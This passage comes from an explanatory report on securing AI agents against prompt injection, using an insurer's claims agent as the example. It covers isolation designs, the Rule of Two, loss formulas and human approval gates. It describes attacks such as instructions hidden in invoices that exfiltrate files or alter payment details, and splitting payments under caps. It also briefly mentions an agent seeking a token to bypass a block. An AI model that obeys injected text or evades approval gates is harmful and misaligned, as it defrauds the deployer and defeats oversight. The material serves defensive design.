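Most of the coding result comes from a separate classifier, meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, which passed about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging, though the attacks that reached Fable may have been the weaker ones, since the classifier had already diverted anything that looked like hacking. An insurer should at least find out which model answers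 when something in a claim file triggers a filter.

Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact system and risk detection with each attempt. The browser test was less demanding because nobody adapted the attacks to the safeguards, so the zero in that row is the kind of result that Nasr and colleagues warn about.

Attackers can succeed much more often if they can retry. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁵, or more than 94%. The measured rates were well below that even after 200 attempts, so the attack must have failed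 every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

In the same February tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By September, with a stronger attacker and newer models, coding was the most vulnerable setting and operating a computer was nearly safe. A low attack success rate may only mean that nobody has built a good attacker yet. Automated attackers are improving quickly. OpenAI reports that its program GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues, however, people beat the automated search. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models, so improvements in the attacker also help the defence.

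Most of these tests count an attack as successful when the agent does something it plainly shouldn't, such as sending private data to a stranger. But someone who writes to a claims agent usually wants it to do something it's allowed to do, such as approve a claim, and neither a probe nor an action classifier can easily distinguish a wrong approval from a right one. Results on these benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how often a planted sentence would change a close decision.

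### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Training and classifiers make attacks less likely to succeed. Some developers instead try to build the agent so that an injected instruction can't trigger actions even if it fools a model. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, with one model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads the text but has no tools.

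Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a working system called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. With the kitchen claim, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the insurer's instruction and the list of tools, but nothing from the claimant. It writes a short program, which might take the cause, date and amount from the documents, look up the policy, and pay if the policy covers the damage and the amount is below €5,000.
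2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in the cause, date and amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks every tool call against the insurer's rules, for example that the bank account must come from the policy record.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden text with an instruction to email the claim file to an outsider. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the reading model can't send email. If the hidden text also gives a different account number, the software can refuse the payment because the number came from the invoice. These protections hold even if the reading model follows the hidden text, provided the insurer wrote the right rules. This is an advantage over a classifier, which a better-written attack might get past.

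*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six designs. In one, a separate model call handles each document, so an instruction in one applicant's CV can't lower another applicant's score. Meta's related Rule of Two limits which risky abilities an agent has at the same time.

The EU's AI Act may push companies to build limits on an agent's privileges into the system's architecture. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirement makes such limits mandatory for high-risk systems that call tools. This would affect a bank's lending agent but not the insurer's claims agent, which isn't high-risk.

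### What isolation costs

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, against 84% for an agent without the defence. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that handles payments. The drop is partly because CaMeL has to plan before it reads anything. If the plumber's invoice mentions asbestos found behind the kitchen wall, an ordinary agent can look up whether the policy covers its removal. CaMeL has no step for asbestos unless the planning model included one in advance, so it has to ignore the discovery or hand the case to a person.

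Making an agent plan before it sees untrusted input reduces performance more when the agent works through a screen, because it normally looks at the page to decide where to click next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out a full set of possible paths before it saw any page. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. The agents were also open to a new attack, which the paper calls branch steering, in which an attacker could change what appeared on the screen to send the agent down a path that was in the plan but wrong for the situation.

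Isolation probably suits routine claims, since most of them need the same few facts. It suits complicated claims much less, because the handler has to follow up whatever turns out to be strange.

### False data in a permitted field

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' basic principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Taken literally, this would prevent a claims agent from ever paying a claim based on an invoice. But an applicant's documents are supposed to affect a regulated decision, so the designer has to leave a way for them to do so.

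In the isolated design, untrusted input can affect the decision through the three fields that the reading model fills. The amount has to be a number, and the program may reject anything above €5,000, but it would accept €4,000 even if the repair cost €2,800. The software can record that the figure came from the invoice, but that record doesn't show whether the figure is correct.

An injected instruction can work the same way. A hidden passage might cause the reading model to enter "burst pipe" when the plumber's visible notes describe a slow leak. The planning model and the software would then follow their steps correctly and pay a claim that the policy excludes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't prevent attacks that only distort what a model reports about a text. With isolation, then, prompt injection can mostly do only what false evidence can. The attacker can no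 longer choose the agent's actions, but can still falsify the facts used to choose between them.

Isolation also protects less when the decision needs judgement. If the insurer asks the reading model whether the photographs show sudden or gradual damage, the answer practically settles the claim. The reading model then makes the regulated decision, even though it has no tools, and it is exposed to the claimant's text.

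Most remedies for false evidence are older than AI. The insurer can phone the repair firm on a number from a public register, not the one on the invoice, and check whether the same photograph appeared in an earlier claim. For the recruitment agent, the equivalent check is calling a former employer, and for the finance agent, it is comparing the invoice with the company's own purchase order. These checks work because the person submitting the evidence doesn't control the second source, though a dishonest repair firm would confirm its own false invoice.

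Some facts in an insurance claim are expensive to check independently. Weather records can confirm that a storm hit a street, but there is no public record of burst pipes. An insurer could send a surveyor to every damaged kitchen and would pay fewer false claims, but honest policyholders would wait longer for their money, and on small claims the visits might cost more than the fraud they prevent.

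## Why irreversible actions and untrusted input are worse together

An insurer can't afford to check every small claim independently, so it will pay some false ones. Its loss is the amount it pays on those claims multiplied by the share it can't recover. Irreversible payments and untrusted documents each cost the insurer something, but together they cost far more than the sum, partly because of this multiplication and partly because attackers look for payments that nobody can reverse.

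### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula gives the average loss to expect from an agent's wrong actions:

Expected loss = number of cases × chance of a wrong action × loss per wrong action × share not recovered

- The *number of cases* is how many claims the agent handles in a given period, such as a year.
- The *chance of a wrong action* is the share of those claims in which the agent does something it shouldn't, such as paying for damage that the policy excludes.
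- The *loss per wrong action* is the average amount the insurer loses each time, before it tries to get anything back.
- The *share not recovered* is the fraction of that money that the insurer never gets back.

Suppose an American insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 0.5% of them, at $200 each. (All the figures for this insurer are illustrative.) That makes 50 mistakes and $10,000 in wrong payments. If the insurer recovers 90% of the money, it loses $1,000. If it recovers only 10%, it loses $9,000, even though the agent is just as accurate.

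The insurer might also receive 50 manipulated claims, with forged invoices or hidden instructions. If the agent is fooled by 10% of them, it pays five. Each is for $5,000, the most the agent can pay, and the insurer recovers nothing, so it loses another $25,000.

These five payments lower the agent's accuracy only from 99.5% to about 99.45%, so an insurer that judged the agent by its accuracy would barely notice them. But they make up almost three-quarters of the insurer's total loss of $34,000.

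| | Most money recoverable | Little money recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulated claims | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 50 manipulated claims | $3,500 | $34,000 |

The $3,500 figure holds only if the insurer can recover 90% from the attackers too. Starting from $1,000, poor recovery alone adds $8,000 and manipulated claims alone add $2,500. Together they add $33,000, more than three times the sum of their separate effects.

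Any formula that multiplies its terms behaves somewhat like this, so the table is weak evidence by itself. The more important reason the combination is worse is that an attacker can change the terms.

### What an attacker changes

An attacker picks the claims where an agent's mistake will cost the most and prefers money that the insurer can't get back, whereas an accidental error, such as misreading a date, isn't targeted at those claims.

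Bank fraud depended on irreversible payments long before AI agents. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that emptying an American bank account with a stolen password is extremely hard, because the customer can disown the transfer afterwards. Thieves therefore need mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) identifies the recruitment of mules, rather than the theft of passwords, as the bottleneck. A dishonest claimant doesn't need a mule, because the insurer's own agent authorised the payment and the insurer can't disown it.

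The worst action an attacker can make the agent take therefore matters more than the agent's average mistake. In the example, an ordinary mistake costs $200, while a successful attack costs as much as the agent's limit allows. If the agent can also email claim files or change customers' bank details, an attack could do much more harm than a $5,000 payment. Testing the agent's accuracy on ordinary claims would not reveal that risk.

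Suppose the insurer requires human approval for payments of $1,000 or more. Attackers who know this will ask for $999, so the same five successes cost the insurer $4,995 instead of $25,000. They can still take almost $25,000 by sending 250 claims instead of 50, but that requires more policies, identities and bank accounts, which many attackers may not manage to get.

The threshold works only if reviewers stop most of the manipulated claims they see. If they missed more than about 20%, an attacker would expect to make more from $5,000 claims than from $999 ones, and only the fear of getting caught would give them a reason to switch to the smaller claims.

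Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a similar trick. A company had 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per purchase, and could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap, all of it went through. Mohammadi's alternative is a budget that all the agents share. Software outside the agents estimates how much of each payment the company would fail to recover, keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would push it above $250,000. The shared budget let through $459,000 of the transfer, however finely the attacker split it. Because the company recovered most of each payment, its loss stayed within the limit.

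Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating the same claim may gain nothing, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a greater than 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack that works once will probably work again, because the insurer runs the same agent on every claim, whereas a forged invoice that fools one human claims handler might not fool another. Mohammadi also studied recorded runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents in each group took the same kind of external action, such as sending a message or making a payment. This figure may overstate the instruction's influence, since some of the agents'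 tasks probably called for that action anyway.

The insurer also hears mostly about decisions that were too strict, because nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. If the agent wrongly refuses 25 honest claims and 15 of those customers appeal, the insurer will see 15 decisions that were too strict and none that were too generous. Making the agent more lenient in response would help the attackers.

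### The value of waiting

It can be better to delay an irreversible choice even when acting now looks slightly better. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why, using the example of developing a wilderness. Building on the wilderness destroys it permanently, but a developer who waits can still build later and may by then know more about what the wilderness is worth. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made a similar argument.

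The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the insurer holds every $1,000 payment for a day. The hold costs $5 per payment, 2% of payments are bad, and a day is long enough to catch half of the bad ones. The hold then saves an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 per payment, which is more than it costs. If the insurer could recover 90% of a bad payment after sending it, the hold would save only $1, less than its $5 cost. It would also save nothing if nobody checked the payments during the day.

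Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Some information about a claim does arrive that way, such as when another customer submits the same photograph or the repair firm returns a call. But the insurer may have to pay for the first stage of a repair and inspect it to learn whether the firm does honest work, in which case it can't find out by waiting.

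Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, such as mould behind the kitchen walls, so the $5 has to include the policyholder's losses as well as the insurer's. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for keeping options open fails when people are very unwilling to trade spending now for spending later. A policyholder with no savings and a flooded kitchen is in roughly that position.

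Waiting should be especially useful against untrusted input. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which someone wins trust with a plausible story. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the department head did approve it, but an attacker could send an identical email when there was no approval.

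Their argument is informal, and it depends on the agent lacking the evidence to tell the two cases apart when it decides. Holding the action for a day could give the agent that evidence, if someone asks the department head in the meantime. The hold therefore weakens the argument, but only if the check uses a source that the sender doesn't control.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Security researchers usually describe the danger as a combination of abilities. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit the idea to OpenAI, describe every attack as an untrusted source, such as an email, paired with a "dangerous sink", meaning a tool that can change or disclose something.

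*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known version of this problem. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The claims agent does all three, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it email other customers' files to a stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this. Willison usually recommends restricting external communication, because that tends to reduce the agent's usefulness least.

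Willison has little faith in filters said to stop 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. That standard suits data theft, where one successful attack can permanently expose every customer's file. It seems too strict for payments with a low cap, where such a filter prevents about 95% of the loss, at least until attackers adapt to it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

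- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

The claims agent needs all three. Without [A], it couldn't read the invoice or learn what happened in the kitchen. Without [B], it couldn't open the policy or use the payment system. The insurer can restrict [C] by letting the agent prepare payments and letters for a person to release. For claims, the Rule of Two therefore comes close to requiring human approval.

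Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, but soon added an objection. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted input [A] and the power to change state [C] "safe", and Willison pointed out that an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without [B] can change things only where it doesn't matter, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

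Suppose the insurer has a second agent that reads emergency requests from a public web form and sends out plumbers at $150 a visit. It can't see customer records. If someone submits 200 false requests, the insurer owes the plumbers $30,000. On Ayzenberg's reading, the booking system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A developer who takes [B] to mean only private data would count only two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but Willison's objection is still a useful warning, because the rule now depends on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

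The Rule of Two doesn't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. Changing a figure in a claim file and paying $5,000 both count as [C], although the insurer can usually restore the figure. The rule also doesn't protect against false evidence or an agent's own mistakes, which Meta lists among the risks it doesn't cover. Meta also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

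In the Google design that Willison (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, software outside the model intercepts each action and can check whether it is irreversible, whether it involves money and whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. For example, the software might block purchases above $500 and require confirmation for those between $100 and $500. A claims agent would almost always have processed untrusted data recently, so the software would have to use the amount and the chance of recovering the money to separate risky claims from routine ones.

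### Where the formula misleads

The least certain number in the example is the attackers' success rate. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested attacks on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded under 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that adapted its story succeeded 96.7% of the time. If 1% of the 50 manipulated claims succeed, the expected loss from them is $2,500, but if 96.7% succeed, it is almost $242,000.

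Even an excellent test result leaves some room for doubt. Willison (2026) reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that none of 720 attacks succeeded in tests Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent's auto mode, in which software rather than the user decides whether to allow an action. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 separate ones would be. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

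The share not recovered must be a share of the money, not of the cases. Suppose 49 mistakes cost $100 each and the insurer recovers all of it, while one mistake costs $5,100 and it recovers nothing. The average loss per mistake is still $200, and the insurer failed to recover the money in only 2% of cases. Putting 2% into the formula gives a loss of $200, but the insurer has lost $5,100. This error is easy to make because recovery departments often count cases, and large payments to attackers are the hardest to recover.

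The formula also gives only an average. If mistakes are independent, 10,000 claims will produce between 36 and 64 wrong payments in nearly every year. But suppose a software update has a 1% chance of making the agent misread a common invoice format, causing 1,000 extra wrong payments. At 10% recovery, those cost $180,000. The risk adds only $1,800 to the expected loss, but a small insurer might not survive losing $180,000 in one year.

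*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why handling more claims doesn't remove this risk. As the number of cases grows, the variance of the average loss per case approaches *q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *D*)², where *q* is the chance of a shared failure, *S* is the average loss per case when it happens, and *D* is the average loss per case otherwise. In the example, *q* is 1%, *S* is $18.90 and *D* is $0.90, so the standard deviation stays near $1.79 per claim, about twice the ordinary loss, even if the insurer handles a million claims.

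For regulated decisions, the formula's biggest gap is that it counts only the insurer's money. If the agent wrongly refuses a $4,000 claim, the policyholder bears the loss and the insurer's accounts look better. An insurer that used the formula to tune its agent would tend to make it refuse too many claims. To avoid this, the insurer would have to count the policyholder's losses too, including those from delay.

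### When the combination is acceptable

It can sometimes be reasonable for an agent to make an irreversible decision based on untrusted input. Human claims handlers do this every day, and insurers accept some losses as a result. If human handlers wrongly paid 1% of ordinary claims instead of 0.5%, those mistakes would cost $18,000 instead of $9,000. The difference would offset over a third of what the attackers took from the agent.

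Reviewing everything can also cost more than it saves. The insurer in the example loses $34,000 on 10,050 claims, or about $3.38 per claim. If a review costs $5, reviewing every claim costs $50,250, which is more than the entire loss it could prevent. Xu and colleagues give the general rule that a check is worthwhile exactly when the loss it is expected to avoid at least equals its extra cost.

Darapaneni and colleagues add that an unreviewed mistake can cause later ones. In their conceptual model, a deployer should therefore review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from each is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and nearly all of them when the expected harm is 80% of that cost. If mistakes didn't spread, the best policy in both cases would be to review nothing. These shares depend on invented parameters, and the model treats all actions alike. The insurer can do better by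 focusing review on the claims where it loses the most money. If 400 honest claims a year are for $1,000 or more, reviewing them costs $2,000. Setting the review threshold at $1,000 cuts the attackers' takings by about $20,000, provided the reviewers are good.

Human reviewers may miss dangerous requests. In a study Anthropic published about auto mode, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for permission, and only 13.6% refused it, according to Willison. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. If claims reviewers did as badly as the testers, attackers would keep asking for $5,000, and the threshold would save about $3,400. Claims reviewers could do much better, though, because they look at large payments, while the programmers were approving a stream of commands.

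Automatic limits apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares several fields in which agents act on material written by outsiders. It rates payments as less dependent on the model's judgement, because transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring apply to every payer, human or agent. None of the experimental trading agents it examined enforces a loss limit outside the model, even though they read news and social media posts that anyone can write.

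Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that better average reliability isn't enough for important tasks. An agent's benefits build up gradually, while its failures are sudden and hard to reverse, so people deciding whether to adopt one look at the worst case. That is a good reason to limit the worst case, but not to reject every agent that has one. With a $5,000 limit, the five successful attacks cost $25,000. With a $50,000 limit, they could cost $250,000, and no plausible saving on staff would justify leaving that agent unsupervised.

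Limits cause delays too. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget equal to the company's tolerance allowed only 14% of a sudden burst of purchases, and later purchases had to wait until the budget reset. For an insurer, that burst could be claims from a storm that floods 300 kitchens in one night. The budget would restrict payments the same way in a storm as in an attack, so it would delay honest claims when customers most need the money.

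Caps also work only for losses whose size can be limited. An insurer can limit a payment to $999, but disclosing a patient's medical history even once does the full harm, and a single wrongly renewed prescription can injure someone. For actions like these, Meta's rule against letting the agent act alone seems about right, even if most of the approvals are unnecessary.

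## How a human approval gate works

If the insurer doesn't want its agent to make large payments or send refusals on its own, it needs software that stops the tool call, shows a person what the call will do, and then carries out only what that person approved. Asking an employee to watch the agent isn't enough, because an action that nobody approved can still go through if any of these steps is missing.

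### The steps in order

Suppose the agent decides to pay the kitchen claim and calls the payment tool with the policyholder's account number and the amount, €4,000. A complete gate works like this:

1. Software outside the model *classifies* the call. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that checks each call against the organisation's written rules and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or require approval.
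2. If the call needs approval, the software *holds* it and saves its exact details.
3. The software *shows* the call to someone with the authority to approve a payment of that size.
4. It *binds* the approval to this call, so the approval covers €4,000 to this account and nothing else.
5. It *executes* the saved call once.
6. It *logs* who approved the call, when, and under which version of the rules.

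Without the classification, the insurer has to review everything or nothing. Without the hold, the reviewer learns about the payment after the money has left. Without the log, the insurer can't later prove that a person took part, or notice if a reviewer approves every request within two seconds.

The order of the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the software first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one, and sends everything else to a person. If someone adds a tool and forgets to classify it, its actions therefore go to a reviewer.

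Agents that write and run their own programs are harder to check because one program can contain many tool calls. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses if it finds one. The scan could miss a call that the program builds only while running, so the payment system should also reject any payment without an approval.

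### What the reviewer sees

If the reviewer reads only the agent's summary, they approve a description that may not match the payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this risk in *Approve What, Exactly?*, using 15 language models as approvers. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but an attacker controls the agent and has it add a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card that software had built from the email itself. Across all the attacks in this test, the models caught 30% with the agent's text and 98% with the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

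In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar card for agents that use a web browser. It shows the recipient and amount taken from the form the browser is about to submit, in a part of the window the web page can't alter. In a test with 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

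Neither study used human reviewers. The results show that an accurate card contains the information a reviewer needs to spot these attacks, but a busy claims handler might still miss it.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences along with the proposed action. For the kitchen claim, software could fill in an approval card with the amount, the account and the origin of the account number, link to the invoice, and put the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as unverified. The card still won't expose a forged invoice, because it would correctly show a €4,000 payment to the policyholder.

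### Tying the approval to one action

Suppose a handler approves the €4,000, and the agent then reads a revised invoice and raises the amount to €4,900. If the handler approved "the payment for this claim" rather than a specific amount, the higher amount goes through. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for this weakness in eight systems for running agents, and four of them let the action change after approval.

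European payment law dealt with the same problem for human customers. The code that confirms a remote payment must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt *r* and checks it against the current state of the work, *G*:

valid(*r*, *G*) ⇔ trusted(*r*.actor) ∧ *r*.target = target(*G*) ∧ *r*.version = H(*G*) ∧ allowed(*r*.action, *r*.scope) ∧ ¬*r*.consumed ∧ fresh(*r*, *G*)

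For a payment, the approver must be on the insurer's list, the receipt must name this claim, and the payment must fall within what the approver allowed. The receipt must also be unused and unexpired. H(*G*) identifies the exact version of the work, so a revised invoice would invalidate the receipt and the handler would have to review the work again. An approval given in the test system wouldn't work in the live one.

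The version check could become a nuisance if it covers the whole claim file, because a colleague who adds the plumber's phone number would also cancel the approval. The insurer would do better to check only for changes to what the decision depends on, such as the amount, the account, the policy and the evidence.

The software should also mark the approval as used before it sends the money. In the design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), if the software crashes while sending the money, the approval has already been used, so the agent can't restart and pay a second time. But the payment may not have gone through, so somebody has to check the bank record before approving it again.

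### When nobody answers

In *Right to History* (2026), a request that times out counts as refused. If it counted as approved, a dishonest claimant could get a claim approved just by filing on a busy Friday evening, and a whole backlog of requests could be approved without review. When someone does approve a request, the software repeats its checks on the action, because the agent may have lost a permission during the wait.

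AWS also recommends blocking the action in most cases, or passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager. For an insurer, passing it on is usually better. Blocking a payment protects the insurer's money, but to the policyholder it looks like a refusal with no letter, reason or way to appeal.

While a call waits for approval, the system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the agent carry on with other tasks. It saves the blocked call and tells the agent roughly how long the wait will be. Only the steps that depend on the blocked call have to wait. While the kitchen payment is on hold, the agent can check whether the same photographs appear in an earlier claim. It can also draft a letter saying the money is on its way, but it can't send the letter or close the claim.

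The insurer should write these dependencies into the software, because an agent that has to work them out might close the claim early. An agent that keeps working may also look for a way around the block, as the PocketOS agent did when it looked for a token. A gate on the usual payment tool is nearly useless if the agent can use an emergency payment tool without approval.

### What should trigger the gate

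| Trigger | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Large single payments | An attacker can split a payment; letters and disclosures have no amount |
| Type of action | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | Treats a receipt and a refusal alike |
| Reversibility | Actions that nobody can undo | Ignores how much harm the action does |
| Adverse outcome | Refusals and reductions | Lets fraudulent claims through |
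| Model uncertainty | Cases that the model recognises as unclear | A model that has fallen for a lie may be quite sure of itself |
| Untrusted input | Actions that an outsider may have influenced | In claims handling, it applies to nearly everything |

No single trigger for human approval is good enough for a claims agent. Amount and adverse outcome work well together, because amount catches large payments and adverse outcome catches refusals. The amount trigger also works when a claimant lies about the repair cost, because it checks the sum in the payment call, which is what the insurer will actually pay.

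Untrusted input is a more useful trigger for human approval when the software checks each detail of an action separately. Irshad and colleagues track where each detail comes from, much as CaMeL does. With that tracking, the software could hold only the payments whose account number didn't come from the policy record.

Asking the model how confident it is seems the weakest way to decide when to consult a person. *Safety Sentry* (2026) gives more concrete grounds, such as a missing detail, permission the agent has only second-hand, or several records that all fit the request. Software can check some of these without relying on the model's confidence, for example by counting how many policyholders match a name.

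Official guidance is still fairly general, so an insurer has to set its own thresholds for human approval. Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 that advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act help desk describes its own views on agents as "only preliminary".

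AWS advises letting agents read freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval rules for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Taken literally, this would send every payment and every letter to a person, and reviewers who see every action tend to approve them all. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, even sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of approval requests.

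AWS therefore allows standing approvals, in which a person approves a narrow pattern once and the agent can repeat it. The insurer might approve a letter confirming receipt of a claim, in which only the name and claim number change. AWS advises against approvals as broad as "letters to customers", which would also cover refusals.

### Why the classifier should not read the claim

A second model used as a classifier to decide which actions are risky can take into account context that a rule can't, but an attacker can write some of that context. If the classifier reads the same invoice as the agent, a prompt injection in it that misdirects the agent could also cause the classifier to skip the review.

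For this reason, AWS says that a model exposed to the same untrusted content can't be relied on to classify the risk. The decision should come from fixed rules, which produce the same result every time for the same call. A rule that holds every payment of €1,000 or more doesn't use the invoice as input, so nothing in the invoice can prevent the hold.

A model can still help if it can only add cases for human review. It might flag a €600 payment because the invoice looks strange, but it shouldn't be able to release a €4,000 payment that the rules have held. A claimant who manipulates the model then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allowed.

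### An instruction to ask is not a gate

A software gate blocks the payment tool until someone approves the call. The insurer could instead write "ask a handler before paying" in the agent's prompt. The agent would usually stop and ask, but that would be left to the model, and the payment tool would still work if it didn't ask.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company's browser agent, Operator, made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks when it ran without safeguards. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before risky actions, and estimates that this cut the risk by about 90%.

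The figures below show how often the models asked for approval when they should have. They come from the Operator system card and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
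| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The Operator figure comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI considers the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors. The tests may also have changed between cards, so small differences mean little. Still, the general rate barely moved in 18 months, while the models improved greatly in other ways. The figures also don't count needless questions, so a model that asked about everything would score 100%.

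These results are good for someone doing their own shopping but less reassuring for an insurer. If an insurer's agent made 400 payments a year that needed approval and requested it for 98% of them, eight would go out without anyone seeing them, and an attacker would try to get a payment through this way.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI puts the rules on when to ask for approval in the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. OpenAI can update these rules quickly, and developers can adapt them to their own products, but they still depend on the model following them. ChatGPT agent's "watch mode" was closer to a real gate. When the agent was working in a sensitive place such as a bank account, the software paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

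### Agents that receive false complaints

An agent may also undo something it did correctly because someone complains. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false accusations. In one task, the agent has already paid €12,000 to the right account. A message then claims that the account is dead, and the agent has to decide whether to reverse the payment and send the money to an account nobody has verified.

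The study used 365 tasks in six areas: coding, web services, social media, files, running software systems, and financial transactions. In 193 tasks the agent first did the work itself, and in the other 172 it took over work that was already correct. A run counted only if the work was correct when the complaint arrived. The agent could read records that supported the work, but the fact that would settle the complaint was in an outside system it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

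The complaints never told the agent what to change. They varied in how they reached the agent, what damage they could lead it to cause, how confrontational they were, what kind of pressure they applied, and which part of the agent's workflow they affected. Some tasks included a stronger follow-up complaint. Claude Fable 5 wrote the tasks, and human reviewers checked them.

Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying a fixed series of later events on the system as the agent had left it. In a task about a website's security certificate, for example, they replayed 60 secure connections, which all worked if the agent had left the certificate alone and all failed if the agent had removed it. They counted a run as over-correction if at least one event failed. They used a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge from the transcripts whether the agent had accepted blame. Its judgments matched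 those of human experts on 85% of 60 runs.

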